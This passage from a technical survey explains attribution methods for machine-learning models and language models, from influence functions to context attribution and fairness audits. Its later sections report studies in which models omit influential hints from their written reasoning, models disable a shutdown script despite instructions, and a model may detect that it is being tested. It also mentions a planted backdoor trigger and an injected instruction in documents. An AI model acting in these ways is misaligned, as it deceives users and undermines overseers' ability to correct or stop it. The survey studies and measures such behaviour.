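With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect the change 92% of the time. If the place lies at the edge of the range, half the stretch falls outside, and the test needs twelve queries. The test never raises a false alarm, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when features may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require roughly 20,000 queries. That is practical for many models, but each additional feature multiplies the number by 2.5.

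### Equally good models that rank features differently

Bilodeau's theorem concerns models that behave differently but receive the same attribution. The reverse also happens, when models that predict equally well receive different attributions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this makes three reasonable demands on a ranking of features incompatible:

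- it is faithful, so that one feature ranks above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution;
- it is stable, so that retraining the model does not change it;
- it is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features, not that attributions add up.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, training can produce one model that relies more on $j$ and another that relies more on $k$. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. The proof begins with a complete ranking, which must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model that relies more on $k$, so it is not faithful to that model.

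For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, a model that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_2$ make identical predictions for every real record. Li and colleagues found a milder case when they removed the dominant dimension of their word vectors and the retrained network relied on another. More generally, if two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives another model that is just as accurate, with the two attributions swapped. Conditional replacement does not avoid this problem when the features are fully interchangeable.

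Caraker and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The full development contains 305 theorems and lemmas, most of them written by AI agents in a single session. The central result relies only on the assumption about the two models. Checking the proofs also exposed two contradictions in the assumptions they had first written for other results. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but experiments are needed to test whether a particular data set meets it.

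Correlation between two features is not enough to make their importance ranking unstable. In loan records from Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the ranking never became unstable. In a set of breast cancer measurements, two measures of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and each ranked above the other in about half of 50 models (48% and 52%).

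To see how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. In 68% of the data sets, at least one pair of correlated features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. They call this figure conservative because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But one such pair is enough for a data set to be counted, so a data set with many features is more likely to be counted by chance. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Some of the unstable pairs may also be features that hardly matter, so their order is unimportant.

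A simulation of loan refusals included five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which of 25 models the lender had happened to train.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions over many models, for example 25, and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, but not an applicant refused by one particular model, because the average may describe none of the models accurately. For a single trained model, the ranking is reproducible, and the theorem gives no reason to reject it.

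The same distinction applies to their claim that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are as unreliable as a coin flip. If two training runs produce a model that relies on postcode and one that relies on income, audits of the two should give different results. The result for one model may not hold for its successor, so an auditor needs to repeat the audit after each retraining.

### Where the behaviour came from

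Changing the input to a trained model cannot show why training made it respond as it does. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) observe in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* that saliency maps may show which inputs were important to a model's prediction, but not why. Koh and Liang's influence functions address this by estimating how a prediction would change if one training example had been left out. This differs from the input influence that Datta and colleagues measure.

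Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so Koh and Liang use an approximation. Let $L$ be the loss, a measure of the model's error, and let $n$ be the number of training examples. Removing example $z$ changes the loss on a test point by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters, not its input. The first factor describes how the test loss responds when the parameters change, and the last describes how the training example pulls on them. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. A positive result means that the training example helped the model on this test point.

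The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang therefore tested the estimates on a small image network that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes from removing each example and training further.

One of their experiments shows what this adds. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, but first removed 20 of the 21 children who had not returned. This left 4 children in the training data, 3 of whom had returned. The model then made many errors on children. The cause was hard to see from its weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for a child the model had misjudged, the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times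 as influential on the prediction as any other training patient. Changing the inputs could have shown that the model treated children differently, but not that it had learned this from four patients.

Han and colleagues applied influence functions to BERT on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the second task, removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence and retraining lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. In one test case, the model correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from its passive form. The training examples that most supported this decision included pairs whose second sentence merely repeated words from the first. This suggests that the model may have relied on shared words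 rather than on who encouraged whom.

A comparison of influential training examples with gradient maps gave different results on two tasks. For sentiment, training examples containing the test sentence's most salient word tended to be more influential, so the two methods agreed. For the other task, those examples tended to be less influential. Neither result shows that one of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things.

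Computing influence functions requires the training data and the model's parameters, which an outside auditor rarely has. It can also be slow. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes per test input with only 10,000 training examples. The approximation holds for small changes to the training set, so Koh and Liang leave open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

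### The computation inside

Two networks can give the same output for every input and compute it differently. The running example can be written as

$$f = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f = x_1 + x_2 - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Both networks compute $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ for every input, so you can't distinguish them by changing the inputs and observing the output. Yet at (1, 1) the hidden unit is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

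The difference matters to anyone who wants to alter the model. Setting the hidden unit to zero makes the first network output 1 for every input. Doing the same in the second removes the upper limit on its output, so the output at (1, 1) becomes 2. Learning which computation a network performs requires examining or changing its internal values, as both Li and colleagues and Wang and Lu did. For the same reason, Datta and colleagues could not define proxy use by inputs and outputs alone.

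### Inputs nobody tried

Two models can also agree on every change that anyone tests and differ elsewhere. Let $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and let $g$ equal $f$ except in a small square around (0.55, 0.75), extending 0.04 in each direction, where $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0. An auditor who tries all 121 combinations of inputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 finds no difference. At (1, 1), the two models also have the same gradient, the same response to erasing either input or both, and the same Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with zero as the baseline.

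A finer grid would find this square but could miss a smaller one. A limit on how fast the output can change helps, because a narrow dip must then be shallow. Even so, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when there are many features, no way of choosing queries can do much better than their random sampling. Suppose ten features each range from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit, and the auditor wants to rule out any region where the output rises by 0.05. Such a rise can fit inside any of ten billion separate cells. After a million queries, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1.0001, compared with 1 for guessing.

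This is a worst case, and few models contain such an isolated region by chance. But someone may have put one there deliberately, as Casper and colleagues did when they trained a network to label any photograph with a certain smiley face as a bullfrog. Tests on photographs without the face would not reveal this. An auditor can rule out surprises by testing alone only if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, as with a model that takes ten yes-or-no answers and so has 1,024 possible inputs.

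## What do input changes show about large language models?

A large language model, a neural network that continues text, accepts too many prompts for anyone to try them all. It also outputs text rather than a score for one of a few classes, so researchers must decide which part of the response to examine and how to measure a change in it.

### Measuring a change in a text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it treats every token in its vocabulary as a class, with a score and a probability of coming next. For a response of $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to a prompt $p$, the log-probabilities of the steps add up:

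$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Researchers can measure how much a sentence in the prompt mattered by removing it, keeping the original response fixed, and computing how far the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens falls.

Small effects can add up over the tokens of an output. Halving one token's probability lowers the sum of log-probabilities by 0.69, about as much as lowering the probability of each of 50 tokens by 1.4%. A sentence that supplies the answer can therefore get the same score as one that slightly affects the style throughout. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which removes earlier steps from the record of an AI agent's work, divides the sum by the number of tokens. This makes long and short outputs comparable, but halving one token's probability in a 100-token output then changes the score by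 only 0.007.

Measuring how an input change affects only the disputed token can work better than measuring its effect on the whole sentence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compared ways to detect whether a model took a fact from supplied passages or from what it had learned in training. They scored each method by how often it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average at the disputed token, but 0.67 over the whole sentence.

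Keeping the response fixed can hide the source's influence on repeated details. If a response gives the same year twice, for example, the second mention may seem not to depend on the source, because the model can copy the first.

Researchers must also choose what to put in place of a removed token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token that could stand in the position, weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt. This is conditional replacement, so it has the same drawback as it did for the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns. A token that the surrounding words make almost certain gets a score near zero, even if the model relies on it.

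Researchers can compute only what their access to the model allows. Gradients require the model's parameters, and the scores above require its token probabilities. Some companies' services provide neither, returning only text.

### Gradients for tokens

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) adapted the saliency map to language models in *Jacobian Scopes*. A model represents each input token as a vector $x_t$, and computes its next-token scores from a final vector $y$. The influence of token $t$ is

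$$\left\| v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\|$$

where the direction $v$ determines what the score explains. One backward pass gives the influence of every token in the prompt.

They propose three directions. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the score of one chosen token, the counterpart of Simonyan and colleagues' class score gradient. In one example, it traced the word "liberal" to "Columbia" earlier in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step most changes the whole set of next-token probabilities. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, which controls how confident the model is.

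Fisher Scope also avoids Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to class scores, because adding the same amount to every token's score can change Semantic Scope but not Fisher Scope.

To test the scores, they replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of token vectors with zeros and measured how far the correct token's log-probability fell. They used 1,000 passages for each of two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. The table shows results for three of the twelve combinations of model and task. More negative numbers are better.

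| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, last word | Qwen2.5-1.5B, last word | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.19 | −1.71 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.72 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.68 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.86 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.77 | −1.20 |

The best Scope beat the best older method significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations. The comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it sets the best of three Scopes against the best of two older methods. The differences are also often small compared with the distance from random. The more interesting result is that Fisher and Temperature Scope do so well even though the test measures only the correct token's probability and neither method uses that token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that shift the whole distribution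 are also the ones its most likely predictions depend on.

### Removing sentences from the context

Many systems give a model documents along with the question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask which sentences of the documents led to a given statement in the response. Their method resembles LIME. It removes random sets of sentences, with each sentence having an even chance of staying, and computes the probability $f(v)$ of the original statement each time. The list $v$ records which sentences are present. It then fits a weighted sum,

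$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

with a lasso, which sets most weights to zero. The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$.

Usually only a few sentences matter, so ContextCite needs few runs to fit its weights. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs. On three data sets and two models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat removing one sentence at a time, gradients, attention weights and a measure of similarity in meaning. The tests measured how far the statement's log-probability fell without the top-ranked sentences, and how well the weights predicted the effects of other random removals.

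These tests resemble the way ContextCite learns its weights, so a case with a known cause is better evidence. When an instruction planted in the documents took over the response, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

Random removal can also find redundant evidence, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1) in the running example, or two sentences that both contain the answer. About 8 of 32 random removals delete both sentences. But if five sentences contain the answer, on average only one removal in 32 deletes all five, and more than a third of the time none of the 32 does.

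A weighted sum also cannot capture the effect of sentences that matter only in combination. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates these interactions and reconstructs a model's outputs 20% more faithfully than scores for single inputs do.

Later methods try to avoid repeating the removals for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, which uses the model's attention weights. These weights set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and each of the model's many attention heads has its own. AT2 uses removals on training examples to learn how much each head should count, and can then score a new response without further removals. It performed about as well as methods that do many removals per response, and it can also trace an answer back to sentences in the model's written reasoning.

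The shortcut works better on some models than on others. *Jevidence* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested AT2 on four models with Google's Gemma architecture, where it ranked the right part of the document first in only 27.7% to 43.3% of cases. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed *DeltaTrace* to work on newer kinds of attention too. Its token scores, which can be negative, satisfy completeness because they add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability when the context is masked.

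### When the model already knows the answer

A passage may score low because it is irrelevant or because the model learned the same fact in training and can do without it, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They built 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from documents on which they further trained the model and three from documents it had not seen. They then compared how attribution methods ranked the passages before and after this training. For one Llama model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, where 1 means identical.

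Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That standard is fair for a reader who wants to check the answer, but the further training may have made the model depend less on the passage. If so, a low score correctly measures the effect of removing the passage, and it misleads only when read as a measure of whether the passage is good evidence.

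To tell whether a model answers from the supplied passages or from memory, Abbas and colleagues changed a fact instead of removing it. They replaced a date or other value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, and one that gives the original value has used its memory. Of the answers they could classify, 1.2% came from memory for the smallest of five Qwen models, 13.3% for the largest, and 15.7% for a mid-sized Llama model.

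In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage. Removing one passage at a time detected such answers poorly, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

### Models that return only text

If a service returns neither gradients nor probabilities, one can still remove sentences from the prompt and compare the new responses with the old, but this takes many queries. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) try to avoid these repeated queries in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They first train a small network to distinguish a model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. They then train a second network to pick the prompt sentences that the first network scores as the best fit for a chosen sentence of the response.

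They tested the picks on short biographies that two models wrote from lists of facts. They ran each model on the picked sentences alone and then on the remaining sentences. Another model measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence. The faithfulness gap is the first measurement minus the second, and higher is better.

| Who or what picks the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
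|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, adapted to text-only access | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model itself, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues' method beat the models' own explanations only for Llama, although they state the result without that restriction. LIME did slightly better than their method on both models, but it needs about 1,000 queries per prompt. Their trained networks need 20,000 queries in advance and none afterwards, so they use fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

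The trained networks may have learned which sentences are about the same thing more than which ones the model depends on. When the team measured the original sentence's probability instead of its meaning, simple word matching had a gap of 0.725 on Llama, while the networks had a gap of only 0.124.

### Comparing methods that keep equal amounts of text

Random selection probably scores so badly in that table partly because it picks few sentences. A few random facts are seldom enough to write a biography, and removing them does little harm. Scores of this kind depend on the size of a selection as well as its quality.

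*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines this problem in a published test that keeps each token with probability equal to its attribution score and measures how close the model's predictions stay to the original ones. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more of the text. The table shows the results for a Llama model on film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, and Value Zeroing blanks out tokens inside the network.

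| Method | Words kept on average | Sufficiency score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores come second because they keep ten times as many words as Value Zeroing. To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens on average:

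$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of two tokens on average. With $\alpha = 1/2$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which keep 60%. The order of the tokens stays the same.

After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, and no method was clearly best. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. This may mean that the models need a lot of context, or that the methods rank the top few words badly.

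Grad-ELLM had the best average on the companion test, which removes the important tokens. On one of the two models, however, several older methods had slightly higher averages without the data set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on that data set reached 2.4, while scores on the other four stayed below 0.9.

### Is masking valid for a model that never saw masked text?

Changing equal amounts of text does not help if the altered text is meaningless to the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that masking a token is a valid test only if the model was trained on text with masks. They also argue that an attribution must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it.

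Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B to meet the first condition. The model learned to reconstruct texts in which a mask replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all, so the mask has a learned meaning, "no information here". Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

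This extends to language models what Hase, Jain and their colleagues found when they trained models on erased inputs. It is a strong argument against replacing token vectors with zeros in an ordinary model. It is a weaker argument against ContextCite, because a document with a sentence missing is usually still normal text. Training on masks also doesn't settle what a score means, because a model trained to fill gaps will often infer a masked word from its neighbours, so the word can get a low score even though the model used it.

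### Swapping names, race and gender

Researchers also change a whole attribute of a prompt and check whether the model's decision changes. These experiments need no gradients or probabilities, so they work on closed models. Their design comes from studies in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen and colleagues (2024) varied the stated race and credit score in real mortgage applications. Models from three companies recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in interest rates.

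Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that instructions against bias can fail. They asked models to decide which applicants to interview. In simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

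The two studies found racial gaps in opposite directions, on different tasks and with different models. An audit result therefore applies to the task and wording the auditor tried, and auditors learn more from a prompt close to the one in actual use than from a cleaned-up one.

A name may also suggest age, class or nationality, or be rare. Using many names for each group helps separate these effects from those of race and gender, as does signalling race or gender in another way. Karvonen and Marks found that the college an applicant had attended could also produce a bias. They then located directions in the models' internal values that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, which is good evidence that the decisions had depended on race and gender rather than on other features of the names.

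### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning explains the answer, one can add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave the models worked examples whose correct option was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Cues that pointed to wrong answers lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for these answers, and only 1 of the 426 explanations the team reviewed mentioned the cue.

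In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They looked only at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

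A model's answer can also change by chance, in which case its explanation omits nothing by not mentioning the hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by counting how often answers changed to options other than the hinted one. Suppose a question has four options, and after the hint 30% of answers move to the hinted option and a total of 4% move to the two remaining options. Chance then accounts for about 2 percentage points per option, so the hint caused about 28 of the 30 points.

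*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures two errors, because counting only omissions would reward a model that lists everything in its prompt as an influence. The omission rate is the share of influential pieces of information that the model fails to list, and the false-attribution rate is the share of pieces without influence that it lists anyway. The overall score is one minus the average of the two rates. A model that always answers "none" has an omission rate of 1 and a false-attribution rate of 0, so it scores 0.5, the same as a model that always lists everything.

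These experiments show that a model's written reasoning can leave out a cause of its answer. The rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer, and testing that would require changing the reasoning itself.

### Rewording an instruction

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models had disabled a shutdown script and carried on working, although their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. The models were solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that the machine would soon shut down. One possible explanation is a drive for self-preservation.

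Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and were not told which took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

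This makes ambiguity the more likely cause in that setting, but it does not quite rule out self-preservation. A model with a weak tendency to preserve itself might also follow a firmer instruction. The new wording also emphasized the shutdown more, which may have signaled to the models what the experimenters wanted to see. A sharper test would replace the shutdown with another obstacle to finishing the problems, such as the loss of a file. If the models worked around that just as often, self-preservation would explain little of the behavior.

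Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2025), varied the wording more widely. Some models interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in one case 97% of the time. It took more than one rewording to show that the rate depended on how clear the instruction was, how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation, and where the instruction appeared.

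### Controls

An edit may change less than the experimenter intends. Abbas and colleagues at first replaced dates in the text of passages but not in their titles. A model could then copy the original date from a title and seem to answer from memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates. They found the error when people who judged a sample of the answers disagreed with the automatic labels.

The size of the edit also affects the result. One Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date in the passage was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The model was less likely to use the passage when the date was less plausible. Because the rate depends on the size of the edit, a study should test edits of several sizes and report all the results.

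A model may also detect that something is wrong. The largest Qwen model gave both dates and flagged a problem with the source in 25.7% of cases, while the other five did so in less than 1%. Abbas and colleagues could see this in the model's output, but it would be harder to catch a model that detected a test without mentioning it, and that model might behave differently in real use. Realistic prompts reduce this risk but cannot rule it out.

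Most language models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. Suppose a model approves about half of all applications, and an auditor runs 100 for each of two groups. The difference between the groups' approval rates then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even a real gap of 12 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 applications per group, the standard error is 1 point. Running the same application with a name from each group removes the variation between applicants, but not the model's randomness. Always taking the most probable token removes that too, but the result then applies to a setting that users may never encounter.
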